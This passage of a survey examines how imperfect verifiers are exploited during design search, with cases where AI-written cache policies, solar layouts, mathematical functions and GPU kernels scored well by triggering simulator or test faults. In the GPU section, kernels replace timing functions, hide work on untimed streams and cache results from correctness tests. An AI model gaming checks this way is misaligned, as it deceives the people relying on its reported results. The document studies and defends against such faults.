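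If a complete reference design exists, equivalence checking provides a stricter test by comparing the new circuit with the reference for all inputs, much as LVS compares two sets of connections. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) cites a result for hardware code written by language models: 44.2% of the designs that had passed their simulation tests failed formal equivalence checking. The simulation tests had not tried the inputs on which those designs went wrong.

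### The rule-clean rate as a score

Papers on programs that generate or repair layouts often report how many of the results are free of violations. *DiffPattern-Flex* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for generating libraries of small wiring patterns for lithography studies. A generative model first arranges shapes and spaces without fixing their sizes, and a solver then finds sizes that satisfy rules for width, spacing and area. The paper says the solver ensures a legality rate of 100%, the same rate that *DiffPattern* (2023) reported for an earlier version.

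The legality rate is high because the solver enforces the rules that define legality. The other stated goal is to make the library as varied as possible, and neither goal depends on how the patterns print. That is reasonable for a research library, since a hotspot study may need legal patterns that print badly, but the legality rate would be a poor reason to put a pattern on a real chip.

Repair programs try to remove the violations from an existing layout. AgentDRC, which uses several language-model agents, explicitly aims to minimise the number of violations that remain. On hard cases, it produced a clean layout in 30.4% of single attempts, and the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed was 55.7%. Its success measure counts only violations, so an empty layout would satisfy the width and spacing rules. The agents' tools let them add, move and reshape shapes but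 not delete them, so they can't meet those rules by deleting shapes, but they could still disconnect a wire by moving it.

Liu and colleagues tested for this in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, whose main score again counts only violations. They could not easily run a standard LVS check because the certified deck needs an old version of a commercial tool that few academic groups can still get. Instead, they wrote their own checker to compare the circuit before and after each of 648 successful repairs by three language models. No repair had changed the connections or devices. If the runs were independent, this would put the true rate of such changes below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but some were repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. A stricter version of the audit flagged 116 circuit-breaking edits, all in runs that had already failed the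 rule check.

This is good evidence that the rule-clean score did not reward broken circuits in that setting, but the result may not carry over to agents with more freedom. Wu and colleagues let their agents delete wires and vias, so an agent can easily fix a spacing violation by removing one of the two shapes. EvoDRC therefore rejects any repair that fails a connectivity check on the whole design. With that safeguard, it left 73.5% fewer violations than a published baseline on seven designs. Wu and colleagues note that their check is not LVS. It confirms that each pin still reaches the pins it should, so it detects a cut wire, but it may miss an extra connection that joins two separate wires.

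Other projects run LVS itself. Ho and colleagues run it and the rule checker after every edit. Their trained model raised other agents' solve rates by 12–25%, to as much as 97%, on 100 real cases. *CleanRoute* (2026) reports that all 20 of its analog circuits for an older 130 nm process passed both checks. It omits simulations of the finished circuits' performance on that process because the competing programs could not run on it. Analog circuits are sensitive to the resistance and capacitance of their wiring, so checking that the connections are correct leaves much of their function untested.

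By 2026, several groups were checking connections as well as rules, but none of the success measures described for these repair and routing programs includes simulated printing. AgentDRC, EvoDRC and Liu and colleagues' benchmark all use ASAP7, a research kit that predicts the rules of a 7 nm process. Since no foundry manufactures chips with that kit, nobody can print the repaired layouts and compare the results with the rule check. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) sensibly treats a clean report as proof that a layout is legal, and requires checks of its connections, power, performance and area to establish whether an edit has preserved the design.

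### Rule checkers compared with simulators

Layout files store positions as whole numbers of a small unit, so a checker can measure the gap between two straight edges exactly, without a mesh or a time step. If the rule deck is correct, the result for each rule in it is nearly certain, whereas a stress simulator can get the stress itself wrong.

A rule checker's precision applies to the drawing. Predicting the printed chip requires lithography simulation, which brings back modelling error. *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* notes that practical lithography needs rigorous electromagnetic simulation, but follows academic custom in using a simplified optical model. Adding such a simulator to a rule check fills a gap in the specification, but engineers must then ask how accurate its predictions are.

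A finer mesh or better physics can make a simulator more accurate, but rerunning a rule checker gives the same result. To fill a gap in the checker's rules, someone has to discover the missing requirement and write a rule for it. The checker will then catch every later layout that matches the rule, however many candidates a search produces. But a rule broad enough to catch variations of a bad pattern will probably also reject some layouts that would have printed well.

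## Whether more search makes a verifier's errors worse

A simulator makes the same errors whether a search tries 100 designs or 10,000, but the larger search has more chances to find both a design that the simulator overrates and a really good one. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how the errors are distributed. Frequent small errors inflate the top design's score but usually leave a good design in first place, whereas a rare large error can put a poor design there.

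### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even if a simulator's errors average zero, the winning design's score will be too high on average, because a design is more likely to win if the simulator overrates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where organisations rank options by estimated value.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let w be the winner and o the truly best design, with s for the score and y for the true quality, as before:

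s(w) − y(w) ≥ s(w) − y(o) ≥ s(o) − y(o).

The first step holds because no design is truly better than o, and the second because w has the highest score. The last quantity is the error on design o, which averages zero. The winner's overstatement is never smaller than that error, so its average is at least zero, and above zero if errors ever change which design wins. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

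The effect can be large even with few designs. If the designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and the winner of ten by 1.54. Clear differences in quality reduce the effect. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler put the overstatement at 0.54 for three designs spaced one standard deviation apart. They had originally calculated 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation.

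The effect is also smaller when designs share the same errors. If a simulator misjudges two equally good brackets by the same amount, choosing between them adds nothing to the overstatement.

### From 100 candidates to 10,000

To see what more search does, let the true quality of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of

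√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118.

True quality contributes 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores. With normal distributions, this means that a design with score s has an average true quality of 0.8s. The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 10,000 lies 3.85 above it. Multiplying by 1.118 gives the winner's score:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | True quality of the best candidate |
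|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 | 3.85 |

The larger search finds a design that is about 1.2 units better in true quality, so people who trust engineering tools are right in this case. The overstatement of the design's quality still grows by half, which matters if the design must meet a fixed limit. If a part needs a quality of 4 to be safe, the design selected by the larger search appears to pass but on average falls well short.

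Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods. Here an engineer would multiply every score by 0.8, which removes the average overstatement but does not change which design ranks first. The correction also requires knowing how large the errors are, including the rare ones.

### Adding one rare fault

Now suppose the simulator also has a fault that gives 10 extra points to one design in 10,000, regardless of its quality. A search that tries n random designs meets the fault with probability

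1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is 1% for 100 designs and 63% for 10,000. A faulty design scores about 10 and the best of 10,000 sound ones about 4.3, so the faulty design nearly always wins, though its true quality is only average.

| Candidates | Chance of meeting the fault | Winner's average quality without the fault | Winner's average quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.24 | 2.22 |
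| 1,000 | 10% | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.45 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.92 | 1.35 |

The search now does best with about 1,000 candidates, and ten times as much computing makes the expected result much worse. With a million candidates, around 100 have the fault, and the search picks the best of those. The chosen candidate's true quality averages about 2.24, the same as that of the winner of a 100-candidate search on a sound simulator.

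The fault raises the simulator's average error by 0.001 points, and an engineer who checked 100 random designs would have a 99% chance of missing it. A winning score of 10 should make the engineer suspicious, but smaller faults are harder to spot. If the fault added 5 points, one faulty design among 10,000 candidates would win about 72% of the time, and its score would be much closer to those of the sound designs.

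### Heavy-tailed errors

Real simulators may have faults of many sizes. Whether more search makes the errors worse then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the verifier's error exceeds x in one design in 1,000x². An error above 6 then occurs in one design in 36,000, while a true quality above 6 occurs in about one in a billion. Almost every design that scores above 6 therefore does so because of the error.

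Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They studied the average true quality of designs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, this average returns to the average of all designs. If the errors have light enough tails and true quality has no upper limit, it rises without limit. Both results require the error to be independent of true quality. The first also requires very large errors to be much more common than equally large true qualities.

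Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that more search will find better designs. In one counterexample, the simulator is exact for designs whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the ordinary designs in between. Roughly one design in a thousand scores above 6, and it is almost always an ordinary design that the simulator has overrated, because only about one in a billion has a true quality above 6. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they are larger for ordinary designs than for excellent ones.

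Keeping a search close to familiar designs may not help either. Developers who train language models often limit how far training moves a model from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can stay within any such limit and still reach any average score by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. Their proof shows that such models exist, but training might not find one.

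Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two learned reward models (models that grade text) gave to tens of thousands of samples. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they ran an optimiser on one of the models. The high scores it found were not extreme enough to cause the failure in their theorem, but the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. A simulator that divides by a distance that can shrink to zero could have much heavier tails than these models, because its score has no upper limit.

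### Why a search that learns finds faults sooner

The calculations so far assume that the search draws its candidates at random. Most design searches use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so they can reach a fault in the verifier after far fewer candidates.

Suppose a design must have four features to trigger a fault in the verifier, and each feature occurs independently in 10% of random designs. Random sampling finds all four together about once in 10,000 tries. If each feature raises the score by itself, a search can redraw one feature until the score rises, keep it, and move to the next. This takes about ten tries per feature, or 40 in total. If the score rises only when all four are present, the search has nothing to guide it and does no better than random sampling.

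The same reasoning applies to searches for drug molecules. A docking program estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. If the program scored each added atom slightly too high, a generator could exploit the error by adding atoms one at a time, raising the score at every step, without having to find a rare molecule.

Gradient optimisers follow a surrogate model's slope directly, even where its predictions are wrong. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) covers searches that fit a surrogate to a database of past designs and cannot run new experiments. It warns that the optimiser is likely to find inputs where the surrogate's prediction is too high. Its method looks for such inputs by taking several uphill steps on the surrogate from known designs, then trains the surrogate to predict lower values there.

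Some simple searches are still useful despite this danger. *Design-Bench* (2022) compared methods for this kind of problem across many fields, and simple gradient ascent did comparatively well. So did CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adapts its proposals to earlier scores. But the comparison measured the quality of the resulting designs, and a surrogate can lead to a fairly good design while greatly overstating how good it is.

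Experiments with language models give some idea how long a learning search takes to find a fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in a model used as a judge. The trained models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, which differed only in their random seeds, collapsed, mostly because the model had learned that the judge would accept an empty answer. One clean run would therefore have been poor evidence that the judge was sound.

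To study what makes a verifier's fault reachable, Egashira and colleagues rewarded arithmetic answers that contained a chosen phrase, whether or not the answers were correct. Common phrases did the most damage when answers containing them were usually worse than average, because training then made those worse answers more common. If those answers were usually better than average, improvement merely stalled. Rare phrases tended to disappear if they came with bad answers, but spread if they came with good ones. A design search might likewise begin to exploit a verifier's fault because the first designs that benefit from it are good for other reasons.

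### Repeated attempts against imperfect tests

Some searches simply generate candidates until one passes. Suppose each attempt at a programming problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct program and a 0.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%.

More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they cannot raise this figure.

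Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They used each set's original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with a much larger set of tests. On the first set, most models wrote at least 200 programs per problem. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them. For some weaker models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

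One study gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for the attempts themselves, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If the penalty for a wrong program was greater than 1, the best number could be zero.

An example shows why the best number of attempts is so low. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a false pass as −1. Half of the problems are easy, and each attempt solves one with probability 50% and never produces a false pass. On the hard half, each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of a false pass. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems. From the seventh attempt onwards, each attempt's expected loss on the hard problems exceeds its expected gain on the easy ones.

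A better generator reduces the share of wrong programs among those that pass, but its remaining errors can be harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. They also cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on the verifier's behavior when it allows almost no false passes, which small trials cannot predict. In the rare-fault example, a trial with 100 candidates would likewise be a poor guide to a search with 10,000. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on how well the generator covers the good solutions, because a verifier can only select from the designs it is given.

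### Random and systematic errors in training

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly shifted from using verifiers to select outputs to training models on their verdicts. It finds that random verifier errors do much less harm than false passes that a model can learn to produce.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs while randomly reversing some of the test results. In its main experiment, the verifier either judged a whole group of attempts at a problem correctly or reversed every verdict in the group. If it reverses them with probability p, the average learning signal is

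(1 − p) × signal + p × (−signal) = (1 − 2p) × signal.

At p = 20%, 60% of the signal remains, in the correct direction. The trained model's score stayed within one percentage point of the result with correct tests, although given the uncertainty the loss could be as large as 2.9 points. At p = 40%, performance dropped substantially. Random errors on individual attempts did more damage than reversals of whole groups, lowering the score by roughly three to five points at a rate of only 10%.

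False passes can do more harm than false rejections even when both are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems, using verifiers with different mixtures of the two errors. Gupta and Joshi report the results for two verifiers with the same signal, 1 − p − q = 0.3, where p is the false-pass rate and q is the false-rejection rate. The model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% with correct tests.

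In all these experiments, the verifier made new random errors each time it judged a problem, so they tended to average out, which systematic errors do not. Egashira and colleagues, whose damaged arithmetic checkers caused progress to stall or collapse, found that a lower error rate can even lead to worse results. One of their checkers accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. When they changed it to accept errors on one side only, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate because the remaining errors all pushed them in the same direction. Using an exact checker at every tenth step largely repaired the stalled runs, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse.

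Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides the best evidence that systematic false passes can be fairly harmless. Zhang trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or about a hundred extra tests per problem. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new problems. Zhang ruled out an average loss above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The rate of false passes did not grow during training.

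The false passes in Zhang's experiment seem to have come from mistakes the models already made, many of them specific to one problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem rarely helps with another, so the models had no general trick to learn. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues planted one trick that worked on every problem.

### Applying these results to physics simulators

All of these training results come from program tests, answer checkers and learned judges. The derivations apply to any score, including one from a physics simulator, but the measured rates and step counts do not.

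Zhang's result is less reassuring for a design search than for training. He measured whether a model became worse at other problems, but a search for a bracket has only one problem to solve. If the simulator passes a bad bracket, that bracket may be the final product, even if the same trick would fail on an antenna. About half of the rewarded false passes in Zhang's main experiment were programs with real bugs, so a person who needed a working program for one of those problems would have received a faulty one.

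The results on random errors apply to few engineering tools, because most tools repeat the same error on the same design. The neutron ray tracer McStas is an exception if every run uses new random numbers. An engineer can then rerun the best-scoring design and expect any lucky error in its first score to disappear. NeutronGym instead uses fixed random numbers, so a search that tries many small variations could select designs that happen to suit one sample of neutrons.

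Small errors in physics simulators may also matter less than the first table suggests. Much of a simulator's error is the same across 10,000 variations on one bracket, so they give it far fewer than 10,000 independent chances to overrate a design. But because the error is shared, when the search finds a region the simulator overrates, most of the designs there get inflated scores, and the search can keep improving them without leaving the region.

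The closest evidence from a physics simulator is still Drela's 1998 airfoil study, in which the wing's useful range narrowed as the optimiser gained shape parameters. The theory predicts this pattern for a specification gap, but the evidence comes from one type of wing. The simulated creatures and braking controllers described earlier show that searches also find solver faults, but those accounts don't record how the chance of finding one grew with the number of candidates.

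## Cases in which language-model search exploited a simulator

The searches that produced the airfoil and the swimming creatures adjusted shapes and small control programs. A language model can write hundreds of lines of new code for each candidate, which gives it more ways to trigger a fault in the verifier. Since 2025, teams working on processor caches, solar panels, mathematics and graphics-processor code have reported designs that scored well because they triggered such faults.

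### A cache policy that lost data

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that it can read much faster than main memory. When a cache is full, a replacement policy determines which block of data to remove. If the program soon needs that block again, the processor has to wait for main memory.

*ArchAgent* searched for better replacement policies for the last cache before main memory. AlphaEvolve rewrote a policy's code, and the processor simulator ChampSim ran it on recordings of 19 programs that use memory heavily. The score compared instructions completed per clock cycle under the new policy and under a standard one, which removes the block that has gone unused longest. The search started from Mockingjay, the best published policy, and broadly followed the rules of an academic competition.

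An early candidate, Policy12, appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3%, or by 4% with prefetching (fetching data in advance), because the simulation lost some of its writes. Some caches let a write bypass them and go straight to main memory, but ChampSim does not support this in the last-level cache. Its only safeguard was an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false, and the team had compiled ChampSim into a fast version that leaves assertions out. When Policy12 bypassed a write, the simulation kept running and the write disappeared. The cache could then keep a more useful block, and main memory had less work.

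A real computer that lost writes would soon give wrong answers or crash. ChampSim could not show this because it is trace-driven, meaning that it replays a recording of a program that has already run. Suppose the program stores a bank balance of 500 and later reads it back. If a real processor lost the write, the read would return the old balance. ChampSim calculates only how long the write and the read take, not the balance itself, so it has no wrong value to detect and continues to the next recorded instruction.

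An ordinary check that the compiler does not remove would have closed this gap. Running the slower version of ChampSim throughout would have taken a long time, since a full simulation of one program could take more than 12 hours.

The gains that the team later reported were much smaller. Policy31 beat the standard policy by 12.2% without prefetching and 8.0% with it, compared with 11.4% and 7.0% for Mockingjay. Its advantage over Mockingjay was therefore

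1.122 / 1.114 ≈ 1.007 and 1.080 / 1.070 ≈ 1.009,

or 0.7% and 0.9%. Policy12's false gains were more than four times as large, but they were not absurd. New policies in this field typically beat earlier ones by 1 to 3%, so a gain of 3% could have passed for a very good result. *ArchAgent* doesn't say what made the team suspicious.

The team also found that some results did not hold up on longer simulations. The search had run at most 100 million instructions per program to finish each simulation within an hour. The team tested its final policies on a billion instructions instead, but this would not have exposed the problem with Policy12, because ChampSim loses bypassed writes on long runs too.

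Changing the programs the simulator ran had a larger effect. With prefetching, Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than the standard policy on recordings from Google's data centres. A new search on those recordings produced Policy62, which was 8.2% faster than the standard policy. A correct simulator can therefore rank policies very differently depending on which programs it runs.

### What ArchAgent's second version changed

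*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) applied the method to prefetchers at three levels of cache, again with ChampSim as the verifier. The competition it followed limits each prefetcher's storage, which ChampSim cannot measure. In the first version, the prompt stated a similar limit, but the language models sometimes ignored instructions, and people had to check the results.

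In the second version, each design includes a function that returns the number of bytes the design needs, and the evaluator automatically rejects any design whose number is too high. However, the language model writes this function along with the prefetcher, so it could understate the size. Gonzalez and colleagues instructed the model to report the size truthfully, had other language models review whether the function matched the design, and checked the final design by hand. They could not have read every candidate closely, since the first stage alone evaluated more than 12,000.

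The storage check would not catch a lost write. Cui and colleagues want searches to use simulations of the actual circuit running real programs. In such a simulation, a lost write leaves old data in memory, so the program is likely to fail or give a wrong answer. They used this method to check an agent's changes to a processor over more than 25 trillion instructions.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested their final design on longer runs, including programs they had not used in the search. It beat the competition's winner by 0.3% overall. It was about 2% better on a single core with limited memory bandwidth, but about 1.5% worse on several cores. With a margin this small, a simulator fault that shifts results by half a percent could change which design wins.

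### Solar panels that floated

A flat solar panel collects little energy when the sun is low. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed that panels arranged in three dimensions, for example as an open cube, could collect several times as much energy from the same roof area. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used a Google system to look for better shapes. A language model wrote programs that placed triangular panels inside a box above the roof.

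The verifier was the 2012 simulator with some small errors corrected. It follows the sun over Boston on 21 June in six-minute steps. At each step, it divides the panels into small cells, traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun, and checks whether another panel blocks it. It then adds up the energy the panels absorb, including light reflected once from another panel.

The first search found a design that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. Some of its panels floated unsupported near the top of the box, and light passed beneath them. The simulator calculated light and shade but did not check whether the structure could stand, which is a specification gap.

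Google's coding agent Antigravity identified the problem and wrote a check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any panel that shares a corner with one it has already reached. If any panels remain unreached, the design receives a large penalty. This rules out floating panels, but it does not test strength. A heavy panel that meets its neighbour at a single point would pass, much as the checkerboards in topology optimisation carried force through their corners.

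The next search found high-scoring designs with slivers less than a millimetre wide and with panels stacked almost on top of one another. The ray tracer did not detect surfaces across such tiny gaps, so several panels could collect the same light. Ray tracers commonly ignore anything very close to a ray's starting point, because rounding errors could otherwise make a panel seem to shade itself. If a ray tracer ignores everything within 1 mm, for example, it treats two panels half a millimetre apart as both being in full sun, and together they seem to collect twice the light that reaches them. Brenner and colleagues also report designs that extended outside the permitted box to avoid shadows.

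After each search, Antigravity and a human expert checked the best designs for anything physically impossible. Antigravity then changed the simulator or the scoring rules to fix the faults, and the search started again. The fixes included penalties for overlapping panels and stricter enforcement of the box's boundaries.

With the repaired verifier, the best design limited to the open cube's panel area collected 2.9% more energy than the cube and 2.3 times as much as a flat panel. The floating design collected about four times as much as a flat panel, but the two multiples are only roughly comparable because the searches may have allowed different panel areas.

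The 2.9% is still a calculated gain for one day of direct sunlight, which Brenner and colleagues chose as an illustration. Another of their designs shows how closely the search fitted that day. Its east–west partitions tilt exactly 19° to the south. At noon on 21 June, the sun over Boston stands

42.4° − 23.4° = 19.0°

from vertical, where 42.4° is the city's latitude and 23.4° is the tilt of the Earth's axis. At noon in late December, the angle is 42.4° + 23.4° = 65.8°. Like Drela's bumps, the partitions suit the one condition in the score, and checks for floating or overlapping panels would not reveal this.

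### Mathematical verifiers that had to be exact

These faults can also affect searches for mathematical objects. A proposed object either has the required properties or does not, but a program may only be able to check them approximately. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited such approximations.

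It happened on the first problem the mathematicians tried. For a non-negative function f, they wanted to make this ratio as large as possible:

[the smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1] / [∫ f(x) dx]².

Earlier work had found functions that reach 0.37 and proved that none can exceed 0.411. The verifier estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score.

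Numerical integration typically uses a function's values at a limited number of points. The program therefore misses a tall, narrow spike between two points, and treats a spike that falls on a point as much wider than it is. Since the score is a ratio, an error in either integral can raise it. In this case, the proven limit made the exploit easy to recognise. For related problems, the mathematicians allowed only step functions, which are constant over intervals of fixed width, and improved several earlier results. They say they would apply the same restriction if they returned to this problem.

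Other problems require a function to stay at or above zero everywhere beyond some point. A program that checks only a grid of values can miss a violation. For example,

(x − 2.005)² − 0.00001

is negative between about 2.002 and 2.008, but positive at 2.00 and 2.01. A check at every hundredth would pass it.

Rounding can hide violations too. Standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 digits, so a computer using them calculates 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ as 0 instead of 1. In one problem, many candidate functions touch zero at chosen points without crossing it, so a tiny error could hide a crossing. The mathematicians compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that stores numbers as exact fractions. For a bound on how densely spheres can fill space, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions.

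The mathematicians used approximate verifiers for some searches. One problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The verifier added up the overlaps between spheres, but rounding often prevents such a total from reaching exactly zero. The mathematicians therefore accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. For the problem of spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof for later, so those results are still candidates.

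An unexpected score can also be right. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the mathematicians thought was the complete answer. They had overlooked the requirement that the roots add up to zero. One of their limiting cases needed real roots of equal absolute value, but five numbers that are each 1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities.

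*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that part of the mathematician's job is to design tests whose scores reflect the intended mathematics.

### GPU programs that fooled the correctness test

A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). KernelBench, a set of test problems, runs each new kernel on a real GPU, compares its output with that of a reference program, and measures its running time. Because it does not simulate the GPU, it avoids errors from an inaccurate hardware model. But *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a language model trained to write faster kernels found faults in both the timing test and the correctness test.

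A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, known as streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so the timer missed work that some kernels had moved to other streams. Other kernels returned a placeholder, and the GPU did the calculation only when the correctness test compared the placeholder with the reference output. These kernels passed the test, but the timer had already stopped. If a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the timer records only 0.1, the kernel appears to run 100 times as fast as it does.

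CUDA-L1 added checks that the output was an ordinary array of numbers, stored on the right device, with memory already allocated to it. A placeholder fails these checks because its numbers do not exist yet.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another set of GPU tests, provides a rare count of exploits. Automatic checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 submissions from coding agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploits were:

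| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 |
| Replacing the timing function with one that reported shorter times | 134 |
| Hiding work on streams that the timer did not record | 100 |
| Saving results during the correctness test and returning them during timing | 67 |

This rate is a poor guide to physics simulators. A kernel runs alongside the program that tests it and can sometimes alter that program, whereas a bracket's shape is only data. The cache policies were more like the kernels, because their code became part of ChampSim.

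### Why the false gains were so large

In the cache and solar-panel searches, the false gains were much larger than the real ones that followed, partly because earlier researchers had already found many of the real improvements. *ArchAgent* notes that existing cache policies already reach about 90% of the best possible hit rate (the share of requests that the cache can answer). That maximum limits real gains, but not the false gains that a simulator fault can produce.

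The other reason is selection, which brings large false gains to the top of the ranking, where people look. Smaller false gains can pass as ordinary progress. Suppose one cache policy is 0.6% better than Mockingjay but a simulator fault makes it appear 0.9% better, while another policy, unaffected by the fault, is 0.7% better. The first policy ranks higher even though it is worse, and its score doesn't look unusual.

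None of the original verifiers detected its own fault. In the solar-panel search, an agent and a human expert had to examine the designs to find the fault. The mathematicians had a proven upper limit on valid scores, but ChampSim's users had no comparable limit that would have shown a 3% gain to be false.

### Whether repairs eventually remove the faults

Some repairs to a verifier remove a whole class of faults, while others block only a particular trick. For example, if a verifier uses exact fractions, no candidate can benefit from rounding errors in its arithmetic. *Kevin* (2025) also describes training a language model to write GPU kernels, and its developers used the narrower kind of repair. Some kernels copied the reference program, some inherited its code, and others contained a faulty kernel and called the reference program when it failed. The developers gave zero reward to any kernel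 that used certain library functions or contained the words "try", "except" or "pass". These rules stop the known tricks, but they also reject sound kernels that use the same words.

Exploits also recur after they have been documented. *CUDA-L1* described hidden streams in July 2025, and in March 2026 *SOL-ExecBench* still counted 100 submissions that used them. *SOL-ExecBench*'s checks caught these submissions, but a verifier without such checks would have accepted them.

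Some teams therefore assume that their repairs are incomplete. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives a language-model judge a list of known exploits and an extra category for unfamiliar ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden correctness tests, then has two language models inspect the winning kernels that pass these tests and run faster than the reference program.

Brenner and colleagues' loop ends when nobody can find another exploit. They report three searches with the repaired simulator, none with a known exploit. Even if the inspections were perfect and the searches independent, three clean searches would be weak evidence. If each search had a probability p of finding another exploit, all three would be clean with probability (1 − p)³. This stays above 5% unless p exceeds

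1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%.

It would take 59 clean searches in a row to bring that limit down to 5%.

Like the older collection of evolutionary cases, these reports include only the exploits that someone noticed. If *SOL-ExecBench*'s checks caught 90% of the exploits, about 65 others got through, and any of them could be the fastest recorded kernel for its task. A team that misses an exploit may publish the false gain as a real improvement.

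## Whether a verifier's errors can be caught before anything is built

Brenner and colleagues repaired their solar-panel simulator only after a search had exploited it. Engineers can also look for faults before a search begins, limit the effect of any that remain while it runs, and recheck the winning design afterwards. These safeguards all run on a computer and usually cost less than building a part, but each catches only some kinds of error.

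### Trying to fool the verifier first

The simplest test is to give the verifier designs that ought to fail. For a stress simulator, these might be brackets with far too thin ribs, bars that touch nothing, or no metal at all. If any of them passes, the verifier has a fault that a search could exploit.

Ding and Do tried to exploit their own scoring before relying on NeutronGym, their environment for designing neutron instruments. One of the nine failures they list involved an instrument in which two pinholes narrow a beam, a sample scatters some of the neutrons, and a detector counts the scattered ones. A small plate called a beamstop blocks the neutrons that pass straight through. The task was to maximise the detector's count. When both pinholes were opened as wide as the rules allowed, unscattered neutrons leaked around the beamstop and were counted as signal. This setting, chosen without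 any model, passed 8 of 25 tasks, once with 11,992 times the target score. Of 35 designs stored as the best known for their tasks, 22 turned out to rely on such leaks.

The ray trace was correct, since the neutrons would have reached the detector. The score had a specification gap because it did not separate scattered neutrons from the direct beam. Limiting the width of the detected pattern would not have closed the gap, because a direct-beam leak makes the pattern narrower. Ding and Do added a geometric check that rejects designs with such a leak before the simulation runs.

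The nine failures are presented as ways to score without designing, but some are false rejections of correct designs. At one point the environment identified the detector by its number of counts, so it treated an extra monitor as the detector and failed correct instruments in three of six cases. Testing a verifier only with bad designs would miss errors like this.

NeutronGym also compares some scores with a physical ceiling. Mirrors can squeeze a neutron beam into a smaller spot only by spreading out its directions, so the intensity I at a monitor obeys

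I ≤ Φ A Ω Δλ,

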